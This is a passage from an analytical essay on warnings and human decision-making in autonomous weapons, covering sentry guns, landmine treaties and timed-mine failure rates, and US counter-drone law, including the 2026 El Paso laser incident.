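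Wounded people may not be able to surrender or retreat. Wood argues that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A soldier clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, while a pilot overhead often cannot, so the law expects more of the soldier. A sentry gun with a zoom camera and several minutes to watch one person is more like the soldier than the pilot. Wood also concedes that a weapon certain to kill every enemy would break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors. He therefore thinks all autonomous weapons arguably need either a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight or a method of use that avoids the problem, such as a single strike.

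In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) went much further and argued that soldiers who cannot harm their enemy are already in that enemy's power. In their example, a group of tanks meets infantry who have only rifles, no radio and nobody else nearby to hurt. The tank crews may order the infantry to disarm but may not simply kill them. If the tanks have their own foot soldiers walking beside them, the infantry can do harm and are lawful targets again.

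On a perimeter, this reading would protect a lone rifleman who faced an armoured turret and had no people or vital equipment within his reach, as long as he obeyed orders and did not try to escape. It would not protect him outside a barracks. Few armies would accept such a broad reading, and Wood himself now says an enemy is truly defenceless only if he is incapacitated or already a prisoner.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, object that critics seldom compare machines with real soldiers, who are often tired, frightened and overloaded. They note that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. They also cite an experiment in which people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. This effect could endanger someone approaching a fence with a spade,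 though it may not affect an operator with a joystick in the same way. Trabucco and Heller want researchers to test soldiers and machines on the same tasks, and do not conclude that machines are already better. Applying Sparrow's lowest standard would also require such tests.

### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC does not want to wait for such a comparison and proposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Its main reason is that no stored profile can cover all the ways people show they are out of the fight. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, especially in swarms or large numbers, may amount to denying quarter. It also points to earlier treaties that protect people more strictly than objects. The 1997 mine ban, for example, covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

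Wood would judge each use separately instead. His approach is most likely to work on the Korean border, though even there a deserter may be coming to surrender. The ICRC's ban would also have little effect on the owners of sentry guns if, as the makers of the Super aEgis II claim, customers already require human approval. The ban would still allow a gun that needs an operator's approval for each shot.

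In *Programmed to Obey*, law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They point out that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man had not surrendered, so Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but he didn't feel like shooting someone who looked so much like a fellow human being.

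An autonomous weapon could end up using all the force that the law permits, every time. Shany and Shereshevsky say their argument rests on choice more than on compassion, in answer to the objection that soldiers also feel anger and fear, which make them kill people they should have spared. When a person decides, the outcome is still open for both the soldier who may shoot and the one who may die.

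They concede that a very large reduction in suffering might outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that held back when the law allowed them to fire. The second concession matters for sentry guns because simple restraint is easy to program. A gun could hold fire on everyone who stops or turns back, including enemy soldiers whom it could lawfully shoot. But a programmer can only write rules for situations he has thought of. Such a rule would not have protected Orwell's soldier, who was on the move and had neither stopped nor raised his hands. An operator might have noticed that he was holding up his trousers, but she could have spared him only if her orders left her free not to fire.

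### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

When attackers are rare, most of the people that classification software flags as hostile are harmless. The checkpoint warnings in Iraq had the same problem. Suppose that 10,000 people approach a perimeter over several years, 10 of them are hostile, and the software classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would flag about 10 hostile people and about 100 harmless ones.

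| | Flagged as hostile | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The software flags about 110 people, and only 9% of them are hostile. A gun that fired at everyone flagged would shoot about ten harmless people for every attacker. For 90% of the flagged people to be hostile, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 9,000. During an invasion, when perhaps half of the 10,000 people are attackers, the same software without that improvement would flag 5,000 people, and 99% of them would be hostile.

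A flagged person who keeps coming after a warning is more likely to be hostile than one who has not been warned. If the warning turns back 66% of the harmless people who have been flagged, as in the earlier example, and none of the attackers, then 23% of those who keep coming are hostile. If it turns back 95%, about two-thirds are. These figures assume that the camera and the warning fail independently, but both may fail with the same people. For example, a shepherd in a storm who has his hood up and carries a crook may look armed to the camera and be unable to hear the warning.

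A 99% reliability figure may be misleading. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that reliability is not a simple measure, because it depends on the setting and the user. It also depends on how often the software makes a judgment. Suppose it checks a man with raised hands once a second and has a 1% chance of misreading him each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a minute is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. A gun that fires on a single hostile reading is therefore far more dangerous than one that needs several in a row. Requiring several readings helps less if something persistent, such as a shadow, causes the same error each time.

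### Stopping the gun

When the system recognises a surrender, it should hold fire until a person decides what to do next. Otherwise someone who has surrendered may walk behind a bush, reappear as a new contact and have to surrender again.

An operator can also stop the gun remotely with a signal sent by wire or radio, the "soft-kill" in Velez-Green's account. How well this works depends on how quickly the operator notices the mistake. If noticing it and pressing the button takes two seconds, a machine gun firing 700 rounds a minute will already have fired about 23. A remote stop therefore works much better during a warning or a pause than after the shooting has started.

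The "hard-kill" is a switch on the machine itself. It works without a link, but somebody has to reach the gun, perhaps while it is firing. It is more useful to guards going out to collect a prisoner, since they can lock the gun before they walk in front of it.

A timer returns the gun to its safe state at a set hour unless somebody renews its permission to fire. An officer who expects farmers at sunrise can set that permission to expire before dawn. The timer cannot respond to a farmer who comes early, and it offers little protection if the officer renews the permission every night out of habit.

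*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes users of existing autonomous weapons as on site, where they can notice changes and deactivate the weapon. The operator of a remote sentry gun may be miles away, so the designers have to decide what the gun will do if the link fails. It can *fail safe*, which means it stops firing, or *fail armed*, which means it can go on firing without supervision.

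A sentry gun that disarms when it loses contact with its operator gives attackers a reason to cut the cable or jam the radio. Keeping the gun armed removes that advantage, but then a storm or careless digging that breaks the link can leave it armed and unsupervised.

Whether a gun should fail armed depends partly on why links fail. Suppose the link is down at random for 1% of the time. Of the same 10,000 people, about 100 will approach during a failure, nearly all of them harmless, and a gun that fails armed will shoot about one harmless person. If the ten attackers also arrive at random, the gun will stop only 0.1 of them on average. But if all ten cut the link first, it will shoot nearly all of them and still only about one harmless person. This is the strongest argument for failing armed, and it applies best where accidental failures are rare.

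A dead link can also trigger an alarm that sends guards to the fence while the gun holds its fire and keeps its lights and siren working. If the guards need five minutes, they will arrive before the walker in the earlier example, who took nearly eight, but not before the runner, who took just over two. Moving the guards closer, or giving them a second control panel near the gun, would close much of that gap without leaving the software to decide whom to shoot. *Working Paper #2* (2018), from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), similarly recommends that weapons delay firing whenever a human could react in time and never engage people autonomously.

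A 1907 convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The ICRC cites that convention as a model for autonomous weapons. It wants users to be able to monitor such weapons, intervene and deactivate them in time. Where that is impossible, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself and to have a separate backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose.

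Such features help, but in the ICRC's view they do not satisfy the duty of precaution by themselves, because instructions given in advance cannot replace the continuing duty to call off an unlawful attack. If an army can choose between two autonomous weapons and only one allows rapid deactivation, the law may require the army to use that one. The army still needs an operator who is watching the person at the fence and has time to deactivate the weapon.

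## Mines: marking, sensors and timed deactivation

A pressure mine explodes as soon as someone steps on it, so a warning has to reach people before they get there. An army can mark the area with a fence or a row of signs, or tell the people who live nearby.

The warning also has to last as long as the mine. A withdrawing garrison can take its sentry guns, but its mines usually stay in the ground, sometimes long after the signs have rusted or someone has taken the fence wire. In Syria, mines and leftover explosives killed or wounded 1,602 people in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Civilians were going home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and the army that might have guarded its old minefields no longer existed.

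### A fence or a timer

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is the main treaty on how armies may use mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and applies on land, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Article 3(11) extends the general rule on advance warning to any emplacement of mines that may affect civilians, so the duty arises when soldiers lay the mine. As under the general rule, warning is not required when circumstances do not permit it.

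For anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, the protocol in effect lets armies choose between fencing off the mines and fitting them with timers. Soldiers may hand-lay mines that last indefinitely only inside a marked perimeter that they monitor, with a fence or other barrier that effectively keeps civilians out. Before they abandon the area, they must clear it or hand it over to another state's forces who accept the same duties. Outside such a perimeter, every mine needs a mechanism that destroys it after a set time and a backup that makes it inoperable, usually by letting a battery run down. Anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, rocket or artillery always need both features, because soldiers cannot fence off an area behind enemy lines.

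The fencing rule has two exceptions. Mines that spray fragments in one direction may go without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays nearby and keeps civilians out. An army also need not maintain the fence if it loses the ground to an enemy attack. The enemy must then maintain the protections as far as feasible, though a force that has just fought its way through a minefield may not know where the edges are. The army that laid the mines must record their positions, but it may withhold the records while either side's troops remain on the other's territory.

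The protocol's technical annex also requires a square warning sign to measure at least 15 centimetres a side and to be red or orange with a reflecting yellow border. It should carry a danger symbol and the word "mines" in the local language and in one of the convention's six official languages. Signs should stand close enough together for a civilian approaching from any direction to see one. Someone with normal eyesight can read letters three centimetres high from about 20 metres in good light. A field 4 kilometres long and 500 metres deep has a perimeter of 9 kilometres, so it would need 300 signs if they stood 30 metres apart, and soldiers would have to replace any that fell down.

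The treaty's definition of a minefield includes a "phoney minefield", an area without mines that an army has made to look mined. A phoney minefield delays an enemy only by warning of mines and harms nobody directly, but local people who discover the trick have less reason to believe later minefield signs.

### Mines dropped near villages in Iran

The rules are looser for anti-vehicle mines. Those delivered from the air need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, and a backup, only "to the extent feasible", but the duty to warn civilians still applies.

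That duty became a practical question in March 2026, when mines were found on the ground in Iran. Three weapons experts cited by CBS News thought they looked like the BLU-91/B, an anti-vehicle mine from the American Gator system. US Central Command declined to say whether it had dropped them. About a week later it released photographs of F-16s carrying four cluster bombs each, which The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified as the mine-dispensing type. The last confirmed combat use of Gator mines seems to have been in 1991, according to TWZ's *Is the U.S. dropping anti tank mines to stop Iranian missile launchers*.

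The BLU-91/B's target profile is a change in the surrounding magnetic field, such as a passing tank makes. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that other vehicles could set it off too. A farmer would have no way of knowing whether his tractor could. The mine also has a timer, which crews can set for periods from four hours to 15 days, that ends the threat by blowing up the mine. This creates another danger because people nearby do not know when it will explode.

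Some of the mines lay close to villages. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether American forces had warned civilians "prior to or after" dropping them. If the aim was to trap missile launchers, an early warning could have spoiled it, and the exception for circumstances would probably have applied. But once the mines were lying in plain view, there was much less surprise left to protect, so a broadcast telling villagers to keep away would have done the attacker little harm.

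### What the limits allow in a field of 10,000 mines

The technical annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines with timers. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days, with the backup mechanism included. In a field of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 remain, the backup has to disable 99% of them.

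Suppose the 10,000 mines are scattered evenly over the field described above, which is 4 kilometres long and 500 metres wide. A person who has seen no sign walks straight across its width and would set off any working mine within a strip half a metre wide. His path covers 250 of the field's 2 million square metres, so on the first day it contains 1.25 mines on average.

| Days after laying | Most mines that may still work | Chance that he steps on one |
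|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 71% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 120 | 10 | 0.1%, or about 1 in 800 |

The figure for day 30 is a worst case, because the backup may already have disabled some of the 1,000. Still, a farmer who returned after a month because he had heard that the mines "last 30 days" could face a roughly one in eight chance of setting one off. A warning about timed mines therefore has to give the later date, day 120. It would have to stay up even after that, because villagers who crossed such a field 800 times by different routes could expect about one explosion.

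These limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, and the protocol does not require anyone to count failures afterwards. The percentages cover only activated mines, so they exclude any mine that lands but never arms, though someone will still have to remove it.

### How often self-destruct mechanisms fail

American officials have put the failure rate far below the treaty's limit. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance of one of its mines remaining active past its set time at six in a million, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration eases Obama era restrictions landmines*. At that rate, only about one in 17 fields of this size would contain any live mines after the deadline.

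The record from the 1991 Gulf War is much worse. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that self-destructing mines had failed 150 times more often than the military reported, according to *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. The auditors drew on clearance work in Kuwait, where deminers had found far more unexploded American mines than the official rate implied. The military usually gave a failure rate of one in 10,000 at the time. If that was the baseline, the real rate was around 1.5%, or 150 mines in the example field.

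The two figures may not measure the same thing, though. The Pentagon's six in a million refers to mines that are still active, while deminers count all remaining mines, including those with flat batteries that a footstep could not set off. A rate of 1.5% would be well within the treaty's 30-day limit, and would break the 120-day limit only if more than 10 of the 150 leftover mines could still explode.

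The difference is small for deminers. They can't tell from the outside whether a mine's battery is dead, and a mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, so they have to treat all 150 as live. A villager deciding whether to plough has to do the same.

The age of the mines is another reason to distrust figures from old tests. The United States has not made new mines for many years (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), so its stockpile is old. A battery that dies early may leave a mine intact but harmless, which would increase the number of mines deminers find without adding much to casualties. A corroded timer could be more dangerous. Current US policy calls for a "robust" programme to check the stockpile, particularly these mechanisms, and its results would be better evidence than either the 1991 dispute or the 2020 claim.

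### Warning ships about sea mines

Amended Protocol II does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 does, and it is the source of the one-hour limit on drifting mines. Article III, in the U.S. State Department's published text, requires states that lay anchored contact mines to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the state must notify ship owners of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit", and must also notify other governments through diplomatic channels.

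So the treaty requires the notice once a navy stops watching its minefield. While the navy is watching, it can hail an approaching merchant ship, but after that only a published notice can warn the crew. But the rule lets the navy delay the notice for military reasons, and it does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since its adoption but has shaped customary law.

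The duty to warn of mines is stronger in peacetime. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain sued. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it watched its coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it had told nobody. The court did not find that Albania had laid them.

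The court found that Albania had failed to notify shipping in general, which corresponds to a standing warning, and had also failed to warn the British ships as they approached, which corresponds to an individual challenge. According to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the court also considered whether Albania had had enough time to notify shipping, and concluded that even if the mines had been laid at the last possible moment, Albania could still have warned ships that were already on their way.

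The judges relied on general principles, including freedom of navigation and "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", because the 1907 convention applies in war. Those considerations of humanity would seem to apply equally to a government that knows of live mines beside a footpath, whoever put them there. In practice, though, a child herding goats there would not have a ship's charts, radio or trained crew looking out for such notices.

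### Spider: an operator decides whether to fire

Engineers have tried to give mines some of the steps they lack. In the American Spider system, soldiers set out control units, each with several small grenade launchers and tripwires. When someone pulls a wire, a signal goes to an operator at a control station, who decides whether to fire. Soldiers can switch the units off, collect them and reuse them.

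Spider restores the last of the six steps, the choice between firing and standing down. It can restore classification and waiting too, but only if the operator can see the intruder. A pulled wire shows that something is there, but it could be a deer. The alert also comes late. If the operator takes five seconds to find the spot with binoculars, a walker will have gone 7.5 metres and a runner 25, perhaps out of the launcher's range. An operator who knows this has a reason to fire before identifying the intruder, so a camera or a sensor placed further out protects the intruder more than the approval step alone.

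The basic design does not restore the spoken warning, but an army could easily add a loudspeaker because the communication link and the operator are already in place.

Early versions of Spider included a "battlefield override" that would have let the tripwire fire the grenades directly. The Army dropped it after campaigners objected. Spider falls outside the 1997 mine ban because an operator makes each decision to fire, but with the override on it would have been an ordinary victim-activated mine, which the ban prohibits. The legal status of the Super aEgis II sentry gun also depends on one setting.

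### POM-3: sensors that tell targets apart

The Russian POM-3 works without an operator. A rocket or vehicle launches it, a parachute slows its fall, and it stands upright on spring-loaded legs with a seismic sensor touching the ground. When the sensor picks up footsteps that match its profile, the mine throws up a charge that bursts in the air and sends fragments in all directions. Russian forces have used it in Ukraine since 2022. It too has a timer, reportedly with settings of up to a day.

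Its developers have claimed that the electronics can tell a person's footsteps from an animal's or from the vibration of a vehicle. This is plausible, because two feet and four feet produce different rhythms. Some press accounts also credit the mine with telling soldiers from civilians, which is hard to believe. Footsteps might reveal roughly how heavy someone is and how fast he is moving, but a farmer carrying a sack of potatoes may tread much like a soldier with a pack. Footsteps also can't show whether a soldier is coming to surrender, and a wounded man dragging one leg might not match any profile.

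The POM-3 therefore restores part of the second step, classification, and none of the three that follow. It is harder to avoid than a pressure mine, even for someone who knows it is there, because a person can set it off from several metres away without touching anything. Deminers who walk up to it may also trigger it, so the sensor that is meant to spare animals makes the mine harder to clear.

### Fields that an army can switch off

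A third idea is to leave mines in the ground and arm them only when an attack is likely. Roque reports in *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now* that the US Army published an illustration of a networked minefield in 2018. By the time of that report, the Army was going ahead with the part that attacks vehicles from above. Interim US rules of December 2025 allow the armed services to buy systems they can activate remotely for "an imminent or probable threat" and deactivate when the threat passes.

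Such a field can stand down completely and repeatedly without self-destructing. If it is armed for only five days a year and harmless people cross at random times, they face almost 99% less danger than in a field that is always armed. The other steps depend on what happens while the field is armed. If each mine fires on contact, a person who enters during those five days is no better off than in an ordinary minefield. Requiring an operator to approve each explosion would restore the same steps as in Spider.

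Warning signs are also less effective around a minefield that can be switched on and off, because villagers can cross it safely for most of the year. A signal that changes with the state of the field, such as a red light or a siren, would remedy this. The American rules require effective advance warning in general terms, but not a signal of this kind. They also do not specify what the mines should do if the link fails, a problem that also affects remote sentry guns.

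| Design | Steps it restores | What an intruder still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mine with a timer | The return to a safe state in step 6, at a fixed date whoever is there | Everything before the date |
| POM-3 | Part of step 2, plus a timer | A warning, time to respond, and any way to surrender |
| Spider | Step 6, and steps 2 and 4 if the operator can see | A spoken warning, unless soldiers add one |
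| Networked field | Step 6 for the whole field | Everything else while it is armed, if the mines fire on contact |

### The mine ban and the states that have left it

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 goes much further than Amended Protocol II. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, whether or not they have timers. It also requires its members to clear the mines already in their territory and, until they do, to mark the mined areas to at least the protocol's standard.

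Russia and the United States never joined the convention. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving it, and Finland followed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania deposited their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so all five states had left by late February 2026. The convention had 162 members by June, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

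A state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, even if the war breaks out during the six-month notice period. In July 2025 Ukraine, which is still a member, declared that it was "suspending" the convention. Abramson reports that the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension. The wartime rule gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, before it has decided to lay any mines.

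All five states remain bound by Amended Protocol II. They may now own anti-personnel mines again, but they must still warn civilians and either fence off the mines or use ones that deactivate on a timer.

Finland's plans are the most detailed. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reported in October that the country was moving to restart production. A Chinese summary of his article, 凤凰网's *为应对可能与俄爆发的战争，芬兰计划在边境埋设一百万枚地雷* (2026), describes a plan for about a million mines of two Finnish designs, one with a tripwire and one with a pressure fuse, for roughly $110 million. Its headline says Finland plans to bury them along the border, but the army's inspector of engineers said that Finland would lay them only in an emergency. He aims to start production in 2028. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles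 for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the date for full capability, which is difficult to reconcile with a 2028 start to production.

The price is about $110 a mine, including training equipment, which leaves little money for sensors or radio links. Tripwires and pressure plates restore none of the missing steps. Finland may buy more advanced mines later. Poland has been consulting manufacturers about millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Lithuania decided in May 2025 to lay anti-tank mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus, according to Gosselin-Malo (2025), *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*. These announcements are mainly about quantity, and none commits a government to a minefield it can switch off.

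American policy has loosened too. On 2 December 2025, the US Department of War (2025), the name the defence department now uses, cancelled the Biden administration's restrictions, which had confined anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Interim rules let regional commanders authorise mines anywhere in the world in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Every mine must have a timer of 30 days or less and a backup, even if soldiers lay it by hand behind a fence. This requirement is stricter than the protocol's and than anything promised in the Finnish announcement. The department gave itself 90 days to draft a permanent policy, and the interim rules apply until the secretary signs one.

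### The case for mines and the case against

The military argument for mines, according to the Department of War, is that they slow attackers, steer them into places where other weapons can reach them and stop them from outflanking a unit, with fewer soldiers. Finland has a small population and a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, finds several causes for Finland's reversal and gives most weight to what Finland had learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine.

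Opponents doubt that mines add much. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news service, the withdrawals are mostly a show of resolve, and mines may harm a country's own citizens more than its enemies. Amnesty International USA also objects to timed mines, because they are as indiscriminate as any others while they are active. That is correct, and the first row of the crossing table shows that a timer gives the walker no protection on the first day.

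Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or wounded at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The Associated Press puts the civilian share at about 84%. Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, where several forces had laid mines during civil wars, so the figures are a poor guide to the harm a million mines would cause if they were stored in Finnish warehouses, or laid in fields that a disciplined army had mapped and fenced.

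Finland is preparing for an invasion, which is the harder case. Engineers would lay mines quickly, perhaps with no time to put up 300 signs a field, and the protocol would excuse them from maintaining the fences if the enemy overran the ground. The people who later walked into those fields would mostly be Finns. A timer would still deactivate the mines after the army had retreated, while an unguarded fence might not last the winter. But in a long war, mines that expire after 30 days would have to be replaced every month under fire, which is presumably part of the appeal of a cheap mine that lasts. A government that wants lasting mines should at least plan how to warn its own people about a minefield it no longer controls, starting with maps kept somewhere safe.

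## Counter-drone defences: warning a pilot who cannot be seen

A drone's pilot is not at the fence to receive a warning, whereas the problem with a mine is that nobody is there to give one. The pilot may be in a car two kilometres away or across a border, and the defenders seldom know who he is. A drone following a route programmed before take-off may have no pilot at all by the time radar detects it.

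A drone is only property, so an army can reasonably use force on it sooner than on a person at a fence. But a mistaken shot can hurt people, such as the passengers of an aircraft in the line of fire or anyone standing where the wreckage or bullets land. The drone may also belong to the defenders' own side.

### From a published no-fly zone to a shot

**The no-fly zone** is the standing warning. On 16 October 2026 three US departments announced a ban on unauthorised drones along the border with Mexico. It runs from the ground up to 400 feet and reaches about 1.15 miles into the United States, according to *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border* (Lopez, 2026). A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses that strip in about a minute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American airspace, publishes such bans as notices, and drone operators are responsible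 for reading them before they fly. A smuggler's pilot in Mexico has little reason to read or obey one, but the ban still helps the defenders because hobbyists who know about it stay away.

American rules require most drones to broadcast by radio an identification number, their position and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller or the take-off point. Soldiers with a receiver can learn roughly where the pilot is, but the broadcast doesn't include a name or telephone number. The absence of a broadcast proves little, because a smuggler can switch the transmitter off and the FAA can exempt government flights.

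**Contacting the operator** is how defenders challenge an individual pilot. A loudspeaker is no use, since few drones carry a microphone. The defenders can send a patrol to the controller's position, phone the registered owner or try to reach the pilot by radio. If a message gets through, they can see on radar whether the drone turns round or keeps coming.

**Jamming or taking over the link** stops many drones without destroying them. A commercial drone that loses its signal will usually hover, land or fly back to where it took off. The pilot sees a frozen picture and knows that something is wrong, but not that he has crossed a boundary, so he may blame the battery and launch again. Taking over the link lets the defenders land the drone where they like, but they have to know how its controller communicates with it. Neither method does much to a drone flying a stored route without a link.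 ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) points out that jamming can also leave a drone disoriented, so that it hits another aircraft or falls on someone.

**Destroying the drone** is the last step. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) lists the means: laser beams, high-powered microwaves, small drones that ram the intruder, and guns, which are used more often on battlefields than domestically. A laser must stay on its target for several seconds, and if it misses, the beam continues into the sky behind the target.

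A laser shot also costs only about three dollars, compared with some four million for a Patriot missile, according to the head of AeroVironment, which makes the laser in the Texas incidents described below (DefenseScoop, *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test*, 2026). An officer thinks hard before firing a four-million-dollar missile at a blip that might be a balloon, but the price of a laser shot gives no reason to wait.

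### What American law requires before force

The Pentagon's authority to do all this inside the United States comes from section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It covers troops, civilian staff and contractors who protect certain military sites and missions. The section permits six kinds of action:

1. detect, identify, monitor and track the drone
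2. "Warn the operator of the unmanned aircraft system or unmanned aircraft"
3. disrupt control of it, for example by jamming
4. seize or exercise control of it
5. confiscate it
6. "Use reasonable force to disable, damage, or destroy" it

The sequence is a list of permissions, although it looks like a graduated response. It does not require a soldier to try the second option before the sixth.

Until December 2025 the U.S. Code mentioned warnings only in that list. Under an amendment of 18 December 2025, the Pentagon's rules must require "all due consideration" for identifying or warning the operator, when practicable, before anyone jams, seizes or destroys a drone. The rules may waive this requirement if it would endanger troops or civilians, let a suspect flee, destroy evidence, or seriously jeopardise an investigation or a court case. The amendment also names the identification broadcast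 as one way to warn the operator. As of 20 June 2026 the code showed no later change.

This is much weaker than the United Nations' Principle 10 for police officers. Troops only have to consider giving a warning, and they can identify the operator instead. The exceptions for escape and evidence could cover nearly every smuggling case, since any warning gives the pilot a chance to leave. Principle 10 has no such exceptions, but it protects a person's life, whereas section 130i mostly concerns a machine that costs a few thousand dollars. The American clause is broader in one respect, because it applies before jamming as well as before shooting.

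The same amendment changed who can object to the Pentagon's methods. The transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, can now give notice that they would harm the safety of civil aviation. The defence secretary must then consult him about reducing the harm, but the transportation secretary has no veto. The amendment also narrowed the Pentagon's immunity, which had covered the whole federal criminal code, to five named parts of it.

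Border officers and police act under other laws. Funk and Toropin report that in December 2025 Congress extended the power to bring down drones, previously limited to a few federal agencies, to some state and local agencies, provided their officers are trained. Each added agency may also be flying its own drones, which someone else's radar could detect.

### Forty-seven seconds

Suppose a radar detects a drone at 1,500 metres, flying straight at a fuel store at 30 metres a second, and the drone can do harm from 100 metres. The formula used for people at a fence gives (1,500 − 100) ÷ 30, or about 47 seconds. The durations in this table are guesses, like those for the sentry guns.

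| Step | Time | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Check the broadcast against a list of friendly flights | 5 s | 1,350 m |
| Look at the camera picture | 5 s | 1,200 m |
| Send the pilot a message and watch for a turn | 20 s | 600 m |
| Jam, and watch for the drone to stop or go back | 10 s | 300 m |
| Fire | 5 s | 150 m |

The whole sequence fits, with less than two seconds to spare. The 20 seconds are enough only if a message can appear directly on the pilot's screen. Looking up a registered owner and phoning him would take minutes, as would phoning another agency to ask whether the drone is theirs, so the defenders need the list of friendly flights on the desk before the radar detects anything. If the radar first detects the drone at 800 metres, the defenders have 23 seconds and have to drop the message to the pilot.

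With many drones, the defenders face no such deadline. *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border as cartel drone use* (Blake, 2026) quotes Brigadier General Brian Filler, a deputy commander of the military task force on the border, as saying that most drones there carry surveillance cameras. A camera drone hovering over a patrol may help a smuggler get past it, but it isn't about to explode, so the defenders can take five minutes to find out whose it is. A balloon drifting at 5 metres a second would take almost that long to cover the same 1,400 metres.

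### The balloons near El Paso

In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a military laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, Texas. DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* established that US troops had not fired it. The troops of Joint Task Force–Southern Border had no authority to shoot down drones in that area, but they had trained the CBP officers to use the laser, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved its transfer. Axios' *Laser weapon that shut down El Paso's skies was LOCUST system* (2026) identified it as a 20-kilowatt laser called LOCUST.

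The officers believed they were firing the laser at a Mexican cartel's drone. An official told NPR that the target appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). DefenseScoop later reported that there were several balloons, but Funk and Toropin wrote for the Associated Press that the laser hit nothing. Most accounts suggest that it hit at least one balloon.

At each step of any graduated response, a balloon behaves like a determined attacker, because it broadcasts no identity, does not answer messages and keeps flying through jamming. Only classification could have saved the balloon, by someone who took the time to look at what it was and how it moved. More warnings would not have helped.

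The people responsible for nearby aircraft needed to know about the shot. According to ABC News, CBP used the laser without telling the FAA, which had doubts about its safety and was due to meet the Pentagon about it within weeks. But internal emails seen by The New York Times indicated that a senior FAA lawyer had warned defence and border officials for days that the FAA would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped. After the balloon incident on 9 February, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

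Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace below 18,000 feet within ten nautical miles of El Paso closed for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". The order lasted 7 hours and 24 minutes and cancelled 19% of the day's traffic at the airport, according to Flightradar24 (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) counted seven cancelled arrivals and seven cancelled departures. The city's mayor said that medical flights had to divert to hospitals some 40 miles away. Although the FAA was complaining that it had not been warned itself, neither he nor the local congresswoman's office heard about the closure until the alert went out.

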